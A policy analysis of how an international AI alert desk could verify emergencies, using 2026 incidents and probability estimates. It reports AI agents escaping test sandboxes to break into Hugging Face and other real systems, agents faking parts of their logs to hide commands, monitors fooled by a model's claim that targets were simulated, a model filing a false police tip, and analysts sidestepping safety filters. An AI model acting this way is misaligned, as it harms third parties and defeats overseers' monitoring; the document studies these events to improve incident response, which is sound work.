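The comparison step would be much harder to copy. When the IAEA tells a government that its evacuation zone is too small, it can point to standards that its member states helped write. Governments have agreed on no equivalent for AI. If intruders steal a model's weights, no international standard specifies whether the developer should suspend its own service, how quickly cloud companies should search for copies, or when a government should order a data centre to disconnect. The escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose would help decide when other countries should get involved, but not whether the developer's response is good enough.

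An AI secretariat could therefore describe what had happened and estimate what might follow, but its view of the response would be only its own opinion. A government that disliked that opinion could reject it as unfounded or biased, and the secretariat would have no agreed standard to cite in reply.

The first standards could be short, and the most useful would pair a condition with an action, as the nuclear ones do. For example, if a model is running anywhere its developer can't stop it, the developer would have one hour to give every affected cloud company the means to recognize it. If weights have left the network, the developer would have to cancel all access credentials and preserve its logs. Specialists would argue over the numbers, but even a generous time limit would let an outside assessor say that someone had missed it.

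It would be risky to wait until an emergency begins to write the criteria for judging it. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi set out seven "pillars" of nuclear safety in wartime on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. They covered basics such as intact buildings, reliable outside power and staff free to decide without undue pressure, and the IAEA later judged conditions at Zaporizhzhia against them. Grossi could write the list within a week because he could draw on standards the agency had agreed over decades.

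## What a small staff could establish about an AI emergency by itself

Even without agreed standards for judging a response, an alert desk could tell governments what had happened, if its staff could find out. Whether they could depends largely on whose records they can read. In July 2026, the victim of a break-in was able within hours to reconstruct most of what the intruder had done, but could not identify the intruder.

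### One break-in, two sets of records

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into part of its production systems. The company used AI models to read its log of more than 17,000 events and produce a timeline and a list of the passwords and access keys that the agents had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system. The company thought the system used either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

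Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking an internal hacking test and had broken out of their isolated environment. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, had asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate odd activity on its systems. The next day they found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those keys because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

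Making that match took very little AI expertise, but it required both lists. A small secretariat could do this well. Victims and developers could each send it digital fingerprints of the keys, servers and files they had found suspicious, and a duty officer could compare the lists in minutes without seeing any passwords. But a developer can't send a list if it hasn't noticed anything suspicious, and OpenAI made the connection only a week after the break-in ended.

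### What would settle each of the four emergencies

The times in this table are rough estimates for people who already have the evidence. Getting that evidence could take much longer.

| Emergency | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it | Skill and computing | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A copy that matches the developer's file, or logs showing that a full copy left | Whoever found the copy; the developer and its cloud provider | Security analysts with ordinary computers; a server with several AI chips if the thief has altered the model | Minutes for an exact match; days or weeks for logs or an altered copy |
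| Loss of control | The model running on a machine that its developer can't shut down | The machine's owner or cloud company; the developer | Security analysts, and AI specialists who can identify a model | Hours for one machine; weeks to search for other copies |
| Large cyberattack by AI agents | Victims' logs for the attack and the AI's part in it; the developer's records for which model it was | Victims and network operators; the developer | Incident responders, with AI to sort thousands of events | Hours for the attack; days or more for the model |
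| AI help with a pathogen | The conversation, and signs that the user acted on it | The developer; police and public health laboratories | Biologists cleared to read dangerous material; little computing | Hours for the conversation; days to months for what the user did |

The developer appears in every row, and it may be the only one who can see misuse of its service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use its Claude models for purposes including cyberattacks and biological misuse, which the company's own staff found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

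Developers don't always look at the evidence they hold, though. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. It started on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest case dated from April. The two victims the company managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

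The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found in August in a batch of records it had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. If an alert desk had asked in late July how many break-ins there were, it would have received an honest but wrong answer of three.

### Four levels of access to a model

Suppose the desk's staff want to examine the model themselves. What they can conclude depends on what the developer lets them use.

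Anyone can try a released model through its **public interface**, the website or paid service that customers use. Within minutes, staff could check whether it gives dangerous instructions in response to a particular request. If it refuses, they have learned little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests may prevent enough testing for a reliable result.

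A **privileged interface** is a connection that the developer opens for testers. Through it, they may get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, read the model's full reasoning or train it further on their own examples. Some interfaces also show the probability the model gives to each possible next word, so testers don't have to ask thousands of times to estimate how often a rare answer would appear. Privileged interfaces are the most useful kind of access for judging severity. A thief can train a stolen model to stop refusing, and testers who have done the same know roughly what the thief now has. But testers can't use the interface to find out whether a theft took place.

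With the **weights**, staff could also study the model's internal workings and compare it closely with a suspect copy. But they would have to protect the files as well as the developer does, or thieves would target the secretariat instead. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing at the developer's offices, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Even full access to the weights would not show investigators what a model had done, because weights normally stay the same while a model runs.

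That record is in the **internal logs**, which can include the model's instructions, its reasoning, the commands it ran and its network traffic. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the difference access makes with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour to tampered training data with high confidence. The firm, which has only its own logs, reaches a partial explanation with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can show that they are harmful but not why the assistant gave them, and later learns that the developer has updated the model. Nobody has tested the paper's proposed method on a large set of real investigations.

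Most outside testers, like the regulator, see only a model's outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "black-box" access and describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations. The opposite is "white-box" access, and researchers disagree about what "grey-box" access, in between, means. Charnock and colleagues use the term for a partial view inside the model, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the logs and settings around the model. A duty officer should avoid the term and ask for the specific item needed, such as the logs.

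On the first night, the desk should ask for logs before it asks for the model, because some records disappear quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how fast it vanishes. The working memory of the AI chips goes first, since the next request may overwrite it. The full text the model was reading is usually lost when the request ends, unless someone recorded it. Weights and training data last longest but usually stay with the developer. The desk's first message to a developer or cloud company should therefore ask it to keep all logs and to copy affected disks before wiping them. Stopping a runaway model matters more than preserving the contents of the chips' memory, which a shutdown destroys.

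### Tests take longer than emergencies

Under the European code of practice, outside evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators of two Claude models released in 2025 had about one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they may find only obvious weaknesses.

Investigating a past incident is slow too, even for experts the developer welcomes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices to study how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three planned to spend two days there but spent six, over two and a half weeks. They published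 their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. METR also has an initial eight weeks to examine the four Anthropic break-ins.

An alert desk can't do this kind of work in time to help with the first decisions, so it would need test results that developers and institutes had submitted beforehand. A hurried test is still useful if it succeeds, because a specialist who gets the model to write working attack code in an afternoon has shown that it can. If the attempt fails, the model may be unable to write such code, or the specialist may have asked in the wrong way.

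### When nobody can reproduce the behaviour

If a government reports that an AI agent sabotaged a company's servers, and the desk's specialists can't get the same model to do it again, the report may still be true. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions.

If a model does something in a fraction *f* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If it happens once in 1,000 runs on average, staff would have a 61% chance of missing it in 500 runs. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In Anthropic's four break-ins, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so 3,000 runs of that length would take at least about 30,000 hours of model time. Running many copies at once would be quicker but very expensive.

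Replays can be misleading, as one of those break-ins shows. An unreleased Claude model stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed the episode from various points, the model kept attacking in most replays. Someone who had seen only those replays would probably have doubted a true report that the model had stopped.

The staff could also be misled by testing the wrong version of a model. Anthropic also built a simulated hacking test that recreated features of the break-ins. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An officer who tested one of the newer models three times would have a 34% chance of seeing no severely harmful action. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating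 that the test was a simulation.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports give the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the random seed, the number from which a computer generates those choices. These details may not be enough to reproduce an incident, because the agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or the developer may have updated the model without announcing it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the version and settings that produced it, but investigators don't yet have one.

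If the specialists reproduce the sabotage, they will have shown that the model is capable of it. That makes the report more believable, but they would still need logs from the company's servers to show that the reported sabotage happened.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of this is hardest with an unreleased model. Outsiders may not know it exists, can't send it questions and have no published test results. Such models have already caused serious incidents. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. That was sensible, but the logs are now the main evidence of how the model behaves.

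Developers have occasionally let outsiders test models like this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without public notice. It could also remove details from the published report. If pilots like this became routine, the desk could at least call someone outside the company who had used an earlier version of the model.

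Even a developer can lose track of its unreleased models. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that everything running on this family of models had stopped. On 29 July, ten days after the first alert, they found another version on the company's own systems and shut it down.

### A stolen model in three countries

Imagine that a government reports that a stolen model is running outside its developer's control and breaking into systems in three countries. The desk has confirmed the sender and can call on ten specialists in AI and computer security. They would start by separating the claims in the message:

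- Someone has broken into systems in three countries.
- AI agents did it.
- The agents run on a particular developer's model.
- Someone stole that model.
- Nobody is directing it.

The last claim is the hardest to test, because a model acting on its own could leave the same traces on a victim's computers as one directed by a thief.

**After one hour**, the specialists know little beyond what was in the message. On their own, they can look for news of outages, check whether the model is already free to download, and read published tests of what it can do. They have to ask the reporting government for its logs and the addresses of the attacking machines. They also have to ask the other two governments whether they have seen the same activity, and the developer whether it can account for its weights. They can responsibly tell other governments that a government has reported the attacks and that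 nobody has confirmed the cause, but it is too early to name the developer. If the reporting government agrees, they can also share the addresses so that others can block them.

**After six hours**, some victims may have sent logs. Ten people would need 14 hours to read 17,000 events, the number in the Hugging Face log, at 30 seconds each, so the specialists would have to use AI. They could then judge whether the three intrusions share servers, tools or stolen passwords, and whether the speed and pattern point to AI agents, but they still couldn't identify the model. They would ask the cloud companies hosting the attacking machines to disconnect them and copy their disks. If the logs support it, they could tell governments that the attacks are real and connected and that AI agents probably carried them out, and explain how to block the attacks. They shouldn't wait for someone to identify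 the model before giving this advice, because in the Hugging Face attack the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

After 24 hours, a cloud company may have found the model's files on a disk. If so, the developer can compare checksums within minutes, and the desk can tell governments whose model it is. A match would show that the model had got out, but not whether a thief took it, an employee leaked it or it copied itself.

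If nobody has found any model files, the agents may be using a model that runs somewhere else, and the specialists should start to doubt that it was stolen. Hugging Face considered two explanations for its break-in, but the attack actually came from a developer's own test. If this attack did too, the developer might be able to end it by switching the test off. The desk should therefore ask every leading developer to check its test systems, including those the alert doesn't mention. It could then tell governments which explanations remain and the evidence for each.

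**After 72 hours**, the specialists could have a good timeline of the break-ins and a list of the machines known to be affected, all from logs that other people sent them. They might well not know yet which model was responsible. Three days after Hugging Face published its notice, neither company had linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. A proper test of the model's abilities would barely have begun. The specialists would be asking the developer for its own test results and details of its search for other copies. If the attacks had stopped, the specialists could say so, but they should add that nobody can confirm every copy is gone.

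### AI models as analysts

Ten people could not keep to this timetable without AI. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They concluded that nobody could have done the job in the time available without AI. Anthropic first scanned its 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records, about one in 52, that the scan picked out.

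But the AI analysts made serious mistakes. One of METR's left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst played down an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's private software. A second thought the first might have been too harsh on the agent, because other agents had approved the attempt.

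Anthropic found a similar weakness in software that monitors its models. In tests after the break-ins, one type of monitor failed to flag the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated. An alert desk should have its AI analysts examine what a suspect model did before they read the model's explanation. The record of the model's actions may also be partly false. METR estimates that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully faked part of the record to show a different command from the one they ran. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

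Staff can measure an AI analyst's reliability during the emergency by mixing records whose contents they already know into the ones it reviews. If the analyst finds 40 of 50 planted signs of intrusion, it is probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too, as long as the planted signs are equally hard to find.

Using a developer's model for this work also makes the desk dependent on that developer. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. METR had the same problem until OpenAI, whose agents it was investigating, gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit tenfold and supplied free credits worth roughly $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign of lies in the model's analysis,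 but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

Hugging Face got around the filters by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. An alert desk should install and test a similar model before it needs one. It could also arrange unfiltered access to models from two competing developers, and it should never rely only on a model from the company under suspicion. If the models disagree about an important event, a person should read the original record. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share blind spots.

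### Expertise without data

Even if developers hold most of the evidence, a secretariat has a reason to employ AI specialists, because they ask better questions. OpenAI first gave METR's team about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. An official without technical training might have accepted the first batch as the full record.

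Specialists may also notice when a developer's answer claims too much. In July Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. By then its researchers had given Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model had mostly carried on. A specialist reading the July account could have asked for that experiment, which a generalist would probably not have thought of.

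But a message from an office full of experts may reassure governments more than it should, because they may assume the experts have examined the evidence when they have only listened to the developer. Anthropic's July explanation was plausible, and it came from people with far more access than an alert desk would have. Outside specialists who checked it only for plausibility might well have approved it.

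A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose again that the desk thinks it 50% likely that intruders have stolen a model, but this time it asks the developer to explain some unusual network traffic. Assume that specialists would find the developer's answer implausible 30% of the time if the model has been stolen, whether or not the developer knows it, and 5% of the time if it hasn't. An implausible answer would raise the probability of theft from 50% to 86%. A plausible one would lower it only to 42%.

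Specialists without data are therefore much better at detecting trouble than at ruling it out. They could be allowed to raise an alert's severity rating on their own judgement, but neither a developer's silence nor a plausible answer should be enough to lower it. The desk should also make clear in each statement what its staff have seen for themselves. "The developer reports no theft, and we have not seen its logs" is less comforting than "we have found no evidence of theft", but a minister who reads it will know that nobody independent has checked.

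## Relying on national institutes and developers

If a minister reads that no one independent has checked a developer's answer, they will want the alert desk to find someone who can check it. In late 2026 the desk could ask a handful of government bodies, which differ widely in what they can see and in whether developers must answer their questions.

### What the main institutes can do

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power to demand answers |
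|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Leading models before release, by agreement | None of its own |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Operating budget of about $15 million | Five large developers' models before release, by agreement | None of its own |
| European Commission's AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists | Can require access to general-purpose models | Yes, backed by fines |
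| China's AI Safety and Development Association and its internet regulator | Mainly the staff of member institutes | The regulator reviews public chatbots before launch | Yes, through the regulator |

Britain's AI Security Institute has priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. A secretariat's desk would have few better sources on what thieves could do with a stolen model. But the institute is a research body with no regulatory powers, so companies help it voluntarily.

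The American institute is now called CAISSI, its third name since 2023, and the name has changed since last spring. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the institute test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the May agreements, developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains. A desk would want someone to have tested those versions. IFP, a think tank in Washington, supplied the $15 million figure and argues that it is far too little.

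A foreign secretariat might find CAISSI an awkward partner. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks serving as industry's main contact in the US government and guarding against "burdensome" regulation by other countries. CAISSI also leads only unclassified evaluations. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. So some of the people in Washington who know most about a dangerous model may be unable to discuss it over an unsecured line.

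The European AI Office has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover foreign models offered in Europe, so they could help when a developer refuses to talk. But they suit investigations that last months, and the law may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

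China has no single national institute. In 2025 a group of universities and state-backed laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions abroad, but its members do the testing. The Cyberspace Administration of China has the legal power. Since November 2025 operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. The Chinese government could probably get information from a developer faster than most Western governments, but it is not obliged to share that information with an international secretariat.

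### What the institutes have learned by testing together

The United States launched an international network of institutes in November 2024 with nine other members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China. Members learned more about testing than about the models from the network's early exercises. In 2025 they tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking. They found that small differences in settings could change a score, and that AI graders sometimes marked answers wrongly.

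Two good institutes can also disagree about the same model. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results for OpenAI's o1. It solved 45% of the American institute's hacking challenges, while the best of the other models tested solved 35%. On the easier challenges in the British set, o1 solved 36% and the best of the others solved 46%. The results differed because the institutes set different challenges, not because either had made a mistake. A secretariat that consulted only one of them would have heard either that o1 was the strongest hacker in the group or that it wasn't, depending on which it asked.

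MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is. A duty officer who receives a test result should therefore ask how much computing the testers used. A model that fails when testers stop after an hour may still succeed for a thief who can keep going for a month.

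### How developers have performed as sources

Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 are an unusually detailed example of a developer reporting on itself. They cover the four break-ins by its Claude models and a false tip that another Claude model sent to the police.

| Event | When it happened | When the people affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April | 27 July, for those the company could reach | 30 July |
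| Fourth break-in | January | After Anthropic found it in August | September |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic began telling the victims of the first three break-ins three days after identifying them. Almost all of the roughly three-month delay came earlier, before anyone at the company had noticed the break-ins. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by two days.

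In one minor case, Anthropic was slow to tell police that its model had sent them a false tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it found a form for tips about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. The police treated the message as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

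A developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and finding it led the company to raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If an alert desk had asked about the classifier during those months, Anthropic could honestly have replied that it was working.

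Two details from the break-ins suggest how a desk might do better than wait for a developer to notice. In one break-in, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic reported that PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it. PyPI therefore had evidence of an attack before the developer knew about it. The second detail is that collecting records to share with METR, an outside organization, led Anthropic to look in places its first search had missed, and it found the January break-in there.

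These disclosures probably make Anthropic look worse than companies that have published less, because it looked for incidents and described them in detail. A developer that never looked would have nothing to report. The desk shouldn't treat a short list of incidents as evidence that a company is safe, or punish the companies that report most.

### What reviewers learned from private evidence

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates how much private evidence can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (acting on aims their developer did not intend). They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version omitted.

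Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The private examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An institute that had read only the public version would have reached the same overall conclusion but been too confident in the monitoring. That overconfidence would matter during an alert, when the developer's main argument may be that its monitoring found nothing.

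Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But outsiders don't see reviews that a company vetoes, so those published under such terms may be more favorable than average.

METR had better terms and much more data in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether the findings depended on the missing information.

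### The encryption warning of December 2026

The way news of some encryption weaknesses spread in 2026 shows how states already triage AI alerts among themselves. The AI companies reportedly began talking to the NSA and the American institute in the summer, when their models were getting better at the mathematics behind codebreaking much faster than expected. The news did not become public until 2 December.

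That day three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Two days earlier Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack on those newer methods. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the warning was about that research or something else.

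Britain's National Cyber Security Centre settled the question on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms already in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms. The British had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about its origin to the NSA.

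Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had reported promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by then.

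Britain's confirmation was useful to governments that had no briefing, because a second state had endorsed the claim. But it was a second opinion only if Britain's own mathematicians checked the result, rather than just reading the American briefing. The separate discoveries by two competing companies are probably better evidence, although those companies may use similar methods.

The same facts also led to different deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadlines for adopting the new standards forward to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. A ministry in a third country might reasonably ask which date to follow. Both dates may be sensible, because the companies can change their systems faster than a health service can, but someone would have to explain that to the ministry.

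An international desk would probably have heard the news on 2 December with everyone else. It could still have been useful that afternoon by asking Washington and London whether the news affected encryption in use now or the methods meant to replace it. Sharing the answer would not have helped attackers, since Whitehouse gave it to reporters the next day. If the desk had sent the answer to every contact point with a short note on what to do, it would have removed much of the confusion without revealing any of the mathematics.

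Secrecy was fairly easy to handle in this case because there was time to withhold the details. If a model were copying itself across several countries, a government that briefed only its allies would leave the other countries hosting copies they didn't know about.

### How other organizations borrow expertise

International organizations have several ways to use outside experts without employing them all, including the nuclear network RANET. Three others would help an AI desk with different parts of the problem.

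The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to designated laboratories in its member states. To gain and keep its designation, a laboratory must pass recurring tests in which it identifies chemicals in samples. For off-site analysis, at least two of these laboratories must examine the samples, and they also receive control samples whose contents the OPCW already knows.

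The system worked well after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Britain identified the poison as a nerve agent and asked the OPCW to check. An OPCW team collected its own samples and sent them to four designated laboratories. On 12 April the organization confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who was responsible.

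Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW was able to explain that the laboratory had correctly detected a precursor of BZ, which OPCW staff had put into a control sample to check the laboratory's work.

An AI desk could test institutes in much the same way, but it would struggle to match the OPCW's sampling. OPCW inspectors collected the Salisbury samples themselves and kept them under seal. A duty officer would usually receive logs that the developer had chosen and copied. If an important file was missing, two excellent institutes could both read the logs correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

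The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) avoids that problem with its own monitoring stations, which send readings straight to its International Data Centre in Vienna. Software lists possible events within hours, and analysts then correct the list. Member states get the raw data as well as the analysis. Under the treaty, the states make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

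After North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, member states had the first automatic results in little more than an hour. The shaking of the ground suggested an explosion, but radioactive gas that pointed to a nuclear one did not reach a monitoring station in Japan until about eight weeks later. Because the centre did not have to say what had caused the shaking, it could share its results straight away.

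That division of labour would suit an AI emergency in which one government accuses another. The desk could send all contact points the addresses of the attacking machines, the times and the file checksums, and leave each government to decide who was behind the attack. But many governments have nobody who can interpret the data. An AI desk also has no monitoring stations, so it would depend on companies and victims for all its data.

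WHO's **Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN)**, started in 2000, is looser. It links hundreds of institutions, including public health agencies, laboratories and aid groups. When a country needs help, WHO describes the skills required, the partners offer people, and WHO coordinates them. During the SARS outbreak in March 2003, WHO brought together 11 laboratories in nine countries to look for the cause. They shared results on a secure website and in daily calls, and within about a month they had established that the cause was a new coronavirus. Their agreement was strong evidence because each laboratory had samples from its own patients.

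GOARN is the easiest of these to copy, since it needs little more than a list of partners, some agreed terms and a small staff. But partners may decline to help, or their offers may come too late for an urgent decision. An AI desk would do best to keep a similar list, admit partners through tests like the OPCW's and, when the question is who is to blame, share raw data with states as the CTBTO does.

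### How much a second opinion is worth

Suppose one alert in 50 is real, and an institute confirms 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. Before anyone checks, the odds that an alert is real are 1 to 49. A real alert is nine times as likely to be confirmed as a false one, so confirmation raises the odds to 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%.

The figure is low because false alerts are so common: among 1,000 alerts, the institute would confirm 18 real ones and 98 false ones.

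Each further confirmation multiplies the odds by nine again if the confirmations are independent, meaning that one institute's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The gain almost disappears if all the institutes read the same developer's logs.

| Institutes that confirm | Each has separate evidence | All read the same logs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 16% |
| Two | 62% | 18% |
| Three | 94% | 18% |

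The right-hand column assumes that the logs point to a real event in 11 of every 12 real cases and in one of every 12 false ones. Each institute misreads the logs 2% of the time. Each still confirms 90% of real events and 10% of false ones, so to the desk it looks just as reliable as before. But a second institute's reading can correct only the first institute's misreading, not an error in the logs themselves. However many institutes confirm, the odds that the event is real can't rise above 11 to 49, a probability of 18%.

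A single source with different evidence would raise the probability more than any number of extra institutes reading the same logs. If two institutes confirm the alert from the developer's logs and a third confirms it from a cloud company's own records, the probability rises to 67%. The officer should therefore next call someone who has other evidence, even if that person is less expert.

A desk that waited for three independent institutes to agree would also miss more than a quarter of real emergencies, because all three would confirm a real event only 73% of the time. If it acted when at least two confirmed, it would catch 97%, and about 41% of the alerts it acted on would be real. That 41% is high enough to justify urgent calls to cloud companies, though perhaps not a public warning. A single confirmation already raises the probability above the 5% threshold for action in the earlier example,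 so the desk can start on minor precautions before the second institute replies.

### Choosing institutes and handling conflicts of interest

The desk should choose institutes by testing them on invented alerts, some of them false, with a deadline of a few hours. This would give it its own estimates of the rates used above, though they would be rough at first. An institute that wrongly confirmed two of 20 false alerts would have a measured error rate of 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Repeating the tests each year would narrow the range and catch institutes that had lost their best people.

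A good list would also include institutes with access to different kinds of evidence. If a model were stolen, the desk might call an institute that has tested the model, one in the country where the suspect servers are, and one in a country under attack. Three institutes with the same agreement with the same developer would be a much weaker set, even if each is excellent.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because the people with the best access usually have something at stake. The home country's institute should give its view early, since it may be the only one that has seen the model. But the desk should not lower an alert's severity rating on that institute's word alone. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, so in most serious cases this rule would apply to one of those governments. It would be easier to defend if it applied to every country from the start.

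An institute may also be part of the incident. On 4 August 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It was right to report the incident, but someone else should judge how serious it was.

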